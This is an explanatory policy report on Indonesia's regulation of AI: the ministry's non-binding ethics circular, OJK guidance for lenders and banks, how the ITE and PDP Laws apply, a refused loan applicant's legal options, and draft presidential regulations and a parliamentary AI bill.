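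In August 2026, Agusman, the head of the lenders' department, said that lenders could adapt their use of AI to their own needs and readiness as long as they paid attention to governance and risk management. Saputra (2026), in *OJK Nilai Implementasi AI Dapat Berdampak Positif bagi Industri Fintech Lending*, also quotes him as saying that lenders needed to ensure that their use of AI was transparent and accountable. As an example of misuse, the article says that borrowers may use AI to alter their identity details when they apply for a loan. Agusman urged lenders to keep strengthening their safeguards against such risks.

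### Guidance for banks, and the missing binding rule

Banks received separate guidance on 29 April 2025. Dian Ediana Rae, who heads banking supervision at OJK, introduced it as a guide to developing and using AI responsibly, according to OJK (2025). It covers management in more detail than the fintech code does. PwC's *Digital Trust Newsflash* (2025) lists risk management, implementation, supervision and audit among the guidance's subjects, along with a survey of rules elsewhere, including the EU's AI Act.

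The guidance is not binding, but it complements binding rules. One of these, according to OJK's *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banks* (2025), is a 2022 regulation on how commercial banks run their information technology. A bank that loses control of an AI system may well have broken that regulation, and an OJK examiner could act on the breach without relying on the AI guidance.

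A survey by the bank association PERBANAS, IBM and K&A found that banks' governance of AI was not yet mature. Disa (2026) reported the results in October 2026 in *Risiko Kebocoran Data Jadi Tantangan Utama Adopsi AI di Perbankan*. Of the 91 people surveyed at 35 financial institutions, 82% considered data privacy a main risk of AI, and 41% regulatory compliance. The survey was small and cannot show whether OJK's guidance had improved matters since the year before.

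As of early December 2026, OJK does not appear to have issued a binding rule specifically on AI. Its 2024 regulation on alternative credit scoring, the use of unconventional data such as phone bills to judge borrowers, would have been an obvious place for one. According to Chambers, the regulation does not specifically address AI, but its requirements on governance, risk and consumer data affect how firms can use AI.

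In the first half of 2026, the regulator also issued three sets of rules on other subjects: online lending, buy-now-pay-later services and a state infrastructure lender (Saputra, *OJK Terbitkan Tiga Regulasi di Bidang PVML Sepanjang Semester I-2026*, 2026). In November it again chose to issue guidelines, this time on cyber security at online lenders (Saputra, *OJK Luncurkan Pedoman Keamanan dan Ketahanan Siber Industri Fintech Lending*, 2026).

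The next opportunity for a binding rule is an amendment to OJK's main online lending regulation, which dates from 2024. OJK was drafting the amendment in October 2026, according to *OJK Susun Rancangan Revisi POJK 40/2024 tentang Fintech Lending, Apa Isinya?* (Saputra, 2026). It could easily include a duty to test scoring models or explain refusals, which would bind every licensed lender, but it is not clear that OJK plans to add one.

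## What can be enforced, and what is meant to replace the guidance

According to VOI, Budi confirmed at the launch that the circular was not legally binding, but said violations would fall under existing laws, including the ITE Law and the PDP Law. Antara News (2023) reported more broadly that companies violating the circular could still face penalties under the applicable regulations. The ITE and PDP Laws apply to a violation of the circular only if the same conduct also breaks one of those laws.

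### What the two laws punish

The ITE Law deals mainly with online transactions and online offences. Article 28, for example, makes it a crime to spread false information that causes consumers a material loss in an electronic transaction. Article 35 prohibits manipulating electronic information so that it passes for authentic, which could cover a deepfaked message from a bank. Both offences require intent, so a company whose chatbot gives customers a false refund policy by mistake would not normally commit either.

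Some duties in the ITE Law do not depend on intent. Article 15 requires operators to run their systems reliably and securely. Under Article 21, the operator of an "electronic agent" (a system that acts automatically) is generally responsible for the transactions it carries out. For example, an airline could not avoid responsibility for a ticket sale by blaming its booking software.

The PDP Law covers companies and public bodies that handle personal data. They must have a legal basis for using the data and keep it accurate and secure. They must also assess the impact of high-risk uses, including automated decisions that significantly affect people, before starting them. The administrative penalties in Article 57 are warnings, suspension of data processing, deletion of data, and fines of up to 2% of annual revenue. Unlawfully collecting, disclosing or using someone else's data can also be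 a crime.

When Budi spoke, companies still had about ten months to adapt to the PDP Law, because its two-year transition ended in October 2024. The law assigns supervision to a new agency answering to the president. The president had still not set up the agency in 2025, and the communications ministry was acting in its place.

The two laws cover the circular's nine values very unevenly:

| Value | What the two laws reach | What they leave out |
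|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Nothing directly | Equality and justice in the design of AI |
| Humanity | Misuse of data about a person's beliefs | Damage to social relations |
| Security | Insecure systems and leaks of personal data | Harm from a secure system that works badly |
| Accessibility | Nothing directly | Unequal access to a service |
| Transparency | The purpose and legal basis of personal data use | Other training data, and labels on AI content |
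| Credibility and accountability | Deliberate falsehoods and automated transactions | Most honest errors |
| Personal data protection | Nearly everything | Very little |
| Sustainable development and environment | Nothing | Electricity and water use |
| Intellectual property | Nothing directly | Training on other people's works |

Other statutes fill some of these gaps. Copyright has its own law, and a 2008 statute prohibits racial and ethnic discrimination. But a company whose voice assistant fails to understand elderly users probably breaks no law, even though it neglects at least two of the nine values. Budi's answer holds for data protection and most of security, but hardly at all for inclusivity, accessibility and the environment.

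### Orders under Article 40A

Eleven days after the launch, on 2 January 2024, the president signed an amendment to the ITE Law that gave the government a broader power. Article 40A makes the government responsible for encouraging a digital ecosystem that is fair, accountable, safe and innovative. For this purpose, it can order an electronic system operator to adjust its system or take other action. The operator must obey or face a written warning, a fine, a temporary suspension or the blocking of its service.

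A ministry official has named the article as a possible way to regulate AI. It could be used to enforce several values that the rest of the ITE Law does not cover. For example, the government might order the company with the voice assistant to make the product usable for elderly people, on the ground that a fair digital ecosystem requires this. The company would have to comply, even though it was free to ignore the circular.

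The power has drawbacks as a way of enforcing ethics. It works one order at a time, so a company cannot know in advance what the government will consider unfair. Members of the public cannot use it themselves and must rely on the ministry to act. The article leaves the details of orders and penalties to a government regulation. The article's wording is also loose enough that a government could use the power against a service it merely dislikes.

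The ministry's best-known interventions against services of this kind relied on other powers. In Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026), Meutya, the current minister, cited one of these interventions, the 2025 blocking of World App, which paid people for eye scans. She described it as a response to the misuse of public data. At the time, the ministry suspended the service's registration as an electronic system operator on the narrower formal ground that one local company behind it was unregistered and had been using another company's registration.

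The second case concerned generative AI. In January 2026 the ministry temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ministry cited a 2020 regulation that requires private operators to keep prohibited content off their systems. It restored access about three weeks later, after X, the social network that hosts Grok, had promised safeguards in writing. The case shows that Indonesia can act quickly against an AI service without an AI law, at least when the harm is visible and the content is already illegal. A lending model that rejects too many applicants from one district would be much harder to notice, and there would be no illegal content to remove.

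### A binding rule for online shops

Trade Ministry Regulation 19 of 2026, the electronic commerce regulation in force since 8 June of that year, requires online sellers to provide something close to the label that Nezar suggested in 2023. Under this modest rule, a customer learns that software recommended a rice cooker, but not whether it did so because the cooker suits her or because the seller earns more on it. The regulation does not require newspapers, hospitals or government offices to disclose their use of AI unless they also sell something online.

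### A refused loan applicant

Suppose a woman who runs a food stall applies for a loan of 3 million rupiah through the app of an OJK-licensed lender. The lender's model rejects her application within a minute, no employee looks at it, and the app tells her only that she was unsuccessful. She wants to know why and wants someone to reconsider.

A person with a complaint against a lender can cite the ministry's circular but cannot bring a claim under it. Its clause on automated decisions may not cover loans, and its transparency clause permits disclosure but does not require it. If the lender does not reply, the circular names no office to complain to and gives the ministry no penalty to impose.

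The fintech code suits her case better, because under OJK's guide a firm should explain its AI in plain language. But OJK cannot punish a lender merely for departing from the guide. If the lender belongs to AFTECH, she could report it to the association's ethics council, but none of the penalties in the association's code would reverse the refusal.

Article 10 of the PDP Law gives her a legal right to object to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal consequences or a significant effect on her. A refused loan plausibly has such an effect if she needs the money to buy stock. But the right to object does not entitle her to an explanation or oblige the lender to change its decision. The law leaves the procedure for objections to a government regulation, which was still a draft in 2025. A clerk's routine approval may also be enough to avoid the word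 "solely", just as it may be enough to avoid "sole" in the circular.

Article 57 weakens this right further because it omits Article 10 from the duties whose breach can lead to an administrative penalty. It does include the duty to assess high-risk processing in advance, so an authority could penalise a lender that had never examined how its model might affect applicants. Such a penalty might lead to better models later, but it would not reverse the decision to refuse this applicant a loan.

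She may get further by asking for her data. The law requires the lender to give her access to the personal data it holds about her, with a record of how it processed them, and to correct mistakes, each within three days. An authority can penalise it for failing. If the data still show a debt that she repaid last year, she can have the entry corrected and apply again. If the data are accurate and the model gives too much weight to her address, access will help her much less. She can also sue for compensation if the lender processed her data unlawfully, though few people would go to court over a loan of 3 million rupiah.

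OJK's consumer protection rules are a refused loan applicant's best route to an explanation. A 2013 regulation required financial firms to give a reason for refusing an application, unless other legislation provided otherwise. Regulation 22 of 2023 now applies and appears to keep that duty. It binds every licensed lender, and OJK can penalise breaches. It also requires firms to handle complaints, and consumers who remain dissatisfied can take a dispute to the financial sector's own settlement body. A lender might object that a refused applicant is not yet a consumer, since the regulation defines consumers as people who hold or use a firm's products, but some of its duties extend to prospective consumers.

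Even then, she may not learn much from the reason. The lender could say only "You did not meet our credit criteria," which is a reason of a sort. OJK wrote its consumer rules for decisions in general, and a duty to give a reason does not necessarily require the lender to identify the factors that weighed most in the model's score. The fintech code is better on this point because it calls for an explanation of the AI itself, but OJK cannot enforce the code.

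### The criticism and the reply

Critics object that the guidance has no sanctions, supervisor or complaint route, and the ministry concedes that it has no sanctions. Rianthi and Kurniawan are also concerned about unclear provisions. Dave Laksono, deputy chair of the parliamentary commission responsible for communications, says a dedicated law is urgently needed. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports him as saying that Indonesia is falling behind Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore is an awkward example to use in arguing for a law, since the Singaporean framework that Indonesian officials studied in 2023 was voluntary.

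The lack of a complaint route is the least excusable of the three gaps. Sanctions need a basis in binding law, which a circular cannot provide. But the ministry could, without a new statute, have named an office to receive complaints about AI, passed on those that involved a breach of existing law, and published a yearly count of the rest. Officials drafting the binding rules would now have a record of what had gone wrong.

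Without such a record, compliance is also very hard to judge. The circular does not ask companies to report on their ethics policies, and OJK's guide has no public register of firms that follow it. The self-evaluations that AFTECH introduced in December 2025 go to the association. A company's published AI principles would show only that it had written some, possibly for a foreign parent company or an investor.

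Officials reply that rules imposed too early would hold back useful technology. Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) reports that Nezar said in October 2026 that the government first needed to map developments "so that our regulatory approach does not become overly burdensome". Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, the ministry's director general for the digital ecosystem, had gone further in June, saying of the planned rules, "This is not about compliance, it is an enabler," in Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026). He cited a study in which around 80% of Indonesians had used AI but its contribution to productivity was only about 13%.

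The worry about burdens is reasonable for a small software firm, which may not be able to afford a lawyer for every product, but Edwin's figures do little to support it. People may get little out of AI because they lack training, suitable tools or a good connection, and the gap opened while Indonesia had no binding AI law. Unclear guidance also has costs, since a bank that does not know what the government will require in two years may put off a project or pay to redesign it later.

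Nezar's own examples also weaken the case for waiting in every sector. In the same October statement he warned that an error by agentic AI, which has authority to act on its own, could be "fatal" in banking and might even cause systemic economic chaos. He also said that misdiagnoses by medical AI directly endangered lives. These examples support starting with binding rules for a few dangerous uses and leaving budgeting apps out of them. The mapping he wants has in any case been going on since at least 2023.

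### From a promised statute to two presidential regulations

Budi said in December 2023 that the ministry was drafting a statute to submit to the House of Representatives, but that it would have to wait until a new legislature was formed after the coming election. Since that legislature took office in October 2024, the ministry, now under Meutya, has concentrated on presidential regulations, which do not need a vote in parliament.

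On 11 June 2026, Meutya said the ministry was drafting one framework on the ethics of AI development and another containing the national roadmap. A presidential regulation would provide only "a broad umbrella". The rules would give priority to ten fields, including health, education, finance, food security and transport. "We are not in a position to regulate the entire sector," she said, and she invited each sector to write its own more detailed rules. The Trade Ministry already had such a rule, then three days old, although the presidential regulation had not yet been issued.

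The drafts were by then with the State Secretariat, the ministry that prepares documents for the president's signature. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) describes them as two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a roadmap for 2026–2029. They set broad principles and are meant to attract investment in talent and infrastructure. Meutya was aiming for release in 2026.

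The ethics regulation would mainly give AI ethics rules a place in the hierarchy of legislation. Ministries could cite it when writing their own rules, and companies could no longer dismiss AI ethics as advice in a circular. Its practical effect would depend on the wording. A provision such as "Companies should pay attention to fairness" would be nearly as hard to enforce in a presidential regulation as in the circular. The refused applicant would benefit only if the regulation, or a later OJK rule based on it, required lenders to explain automated refusals.

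Budiman (2026) writes in *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, a briefing for members of parliament, that the roadmap is meant to make the application of the ITE, PDP and Copyright Laws consistent, not to replace them. Those laws would therefore remain the main source of penalties.

Meutya said the ministry had held public consultations with several companies in the United States and adjusted the draft. Juwita describes the government as under pressure from large US technology firms. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can use a consultation to apply pressure. Foreign developers have a legitimate interest in the rules because they make many of the models that Indonesians use. But they also stand to gain from light obligations, and the people most affected by automated refusals are unlikely to have had the same access to the ministry.

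### Whether a presidential regulation is enough

The Jakarta Post's September 2026 editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* argued that relying only on executive orders and administrative decrees was "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential".

Indonesian law supports this view in part. Under Article 15 of Law 12 of 2011, only statutes and regional regulations may contain criminal provisions, so a presidential regulation could not make it a crime to release a dangerous AI system. It also could not override the PDP Law, for example by giving Article 10 a penalty that parliament left out. The constitution requires a statute for restrictions on people's rights, so a company might challenge a heavy duty imposed only by presidential regulation. A later president could also repeal the regulation without parliament's approval.

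However, a statute takes longer to pass and amend than a presidential regulation, and passing one does not guarantee that it works. The PDP Law provides for serious penalties, but three years after it passed, it still lacked the agency that was supposed to impose them. A presidential regulation that made one authority clearly responsible for AI complaints might do more for the public in its first year than a statute that left later regulations to decide who was responsible.

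As of early December 2026, the president does not appear to have signed either draft. In July, a month after Meutya's announcement, CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) reported that the government was still preparing the roadmap and the ethics rules. In September, Nezar said the roadmap covered five years, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), but 2026–2029 is four years. He may have been rounding, or the period may have changed. At the end of October, Antara News reported that the government was still "formulating" both documents and relying on the ITE and PDP Laws in the meantime.

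In November, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that the ministry was also preparing regulation against attacks by AI agents and working with the national cyber agency, BSSN. This may well be a separate project, since rules on cyberattacks have little in common with a general statement of ethics.

### An AI bill in parliament

On 17 November 2026, Putra reported that Dave's Commission I had proposed an AI bill for the national legislative programme, the list of bills that parliament and the government plan to work on. Dave asked for the bill to be put on the short-term list or, failing that, the medium-term one. He left parliament's legislation body to decide how urgent the bill was, because his commission was still busy with bills on cyber security and broadcasting.

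Bob Hasan, who chairs the legislation body, was open to putting the bill on the short-term list if it had an academic paper, the study that sets out the reasons for a proposed law and its legal basis. Without one, he said, the bill belonged on the medium-term list.

Eight days later, the legislation body and the government agreed on 62 priority bills for 2027. Parliament had proposed 45 of them, the government 15 and the regional representatives' council two (Al Fiqri, 2026, *Baleg DPR-Pemerintah Sepakati 62 RUU Prioritas 2027, Ini Daftarnya*). The medium-term list for 2025–2029 has 210 bills (Asmaaysi, 2026, *Prolegnas Prioritas 2027*). It is not clear whether the AI bill is on either list. If it is among the 62, parliament could start work on it in 2027, but with so many priorities it could easily run out of time. If the bill is only on the medium-term list, it might wait until 2029, six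 years after Budi promised it.
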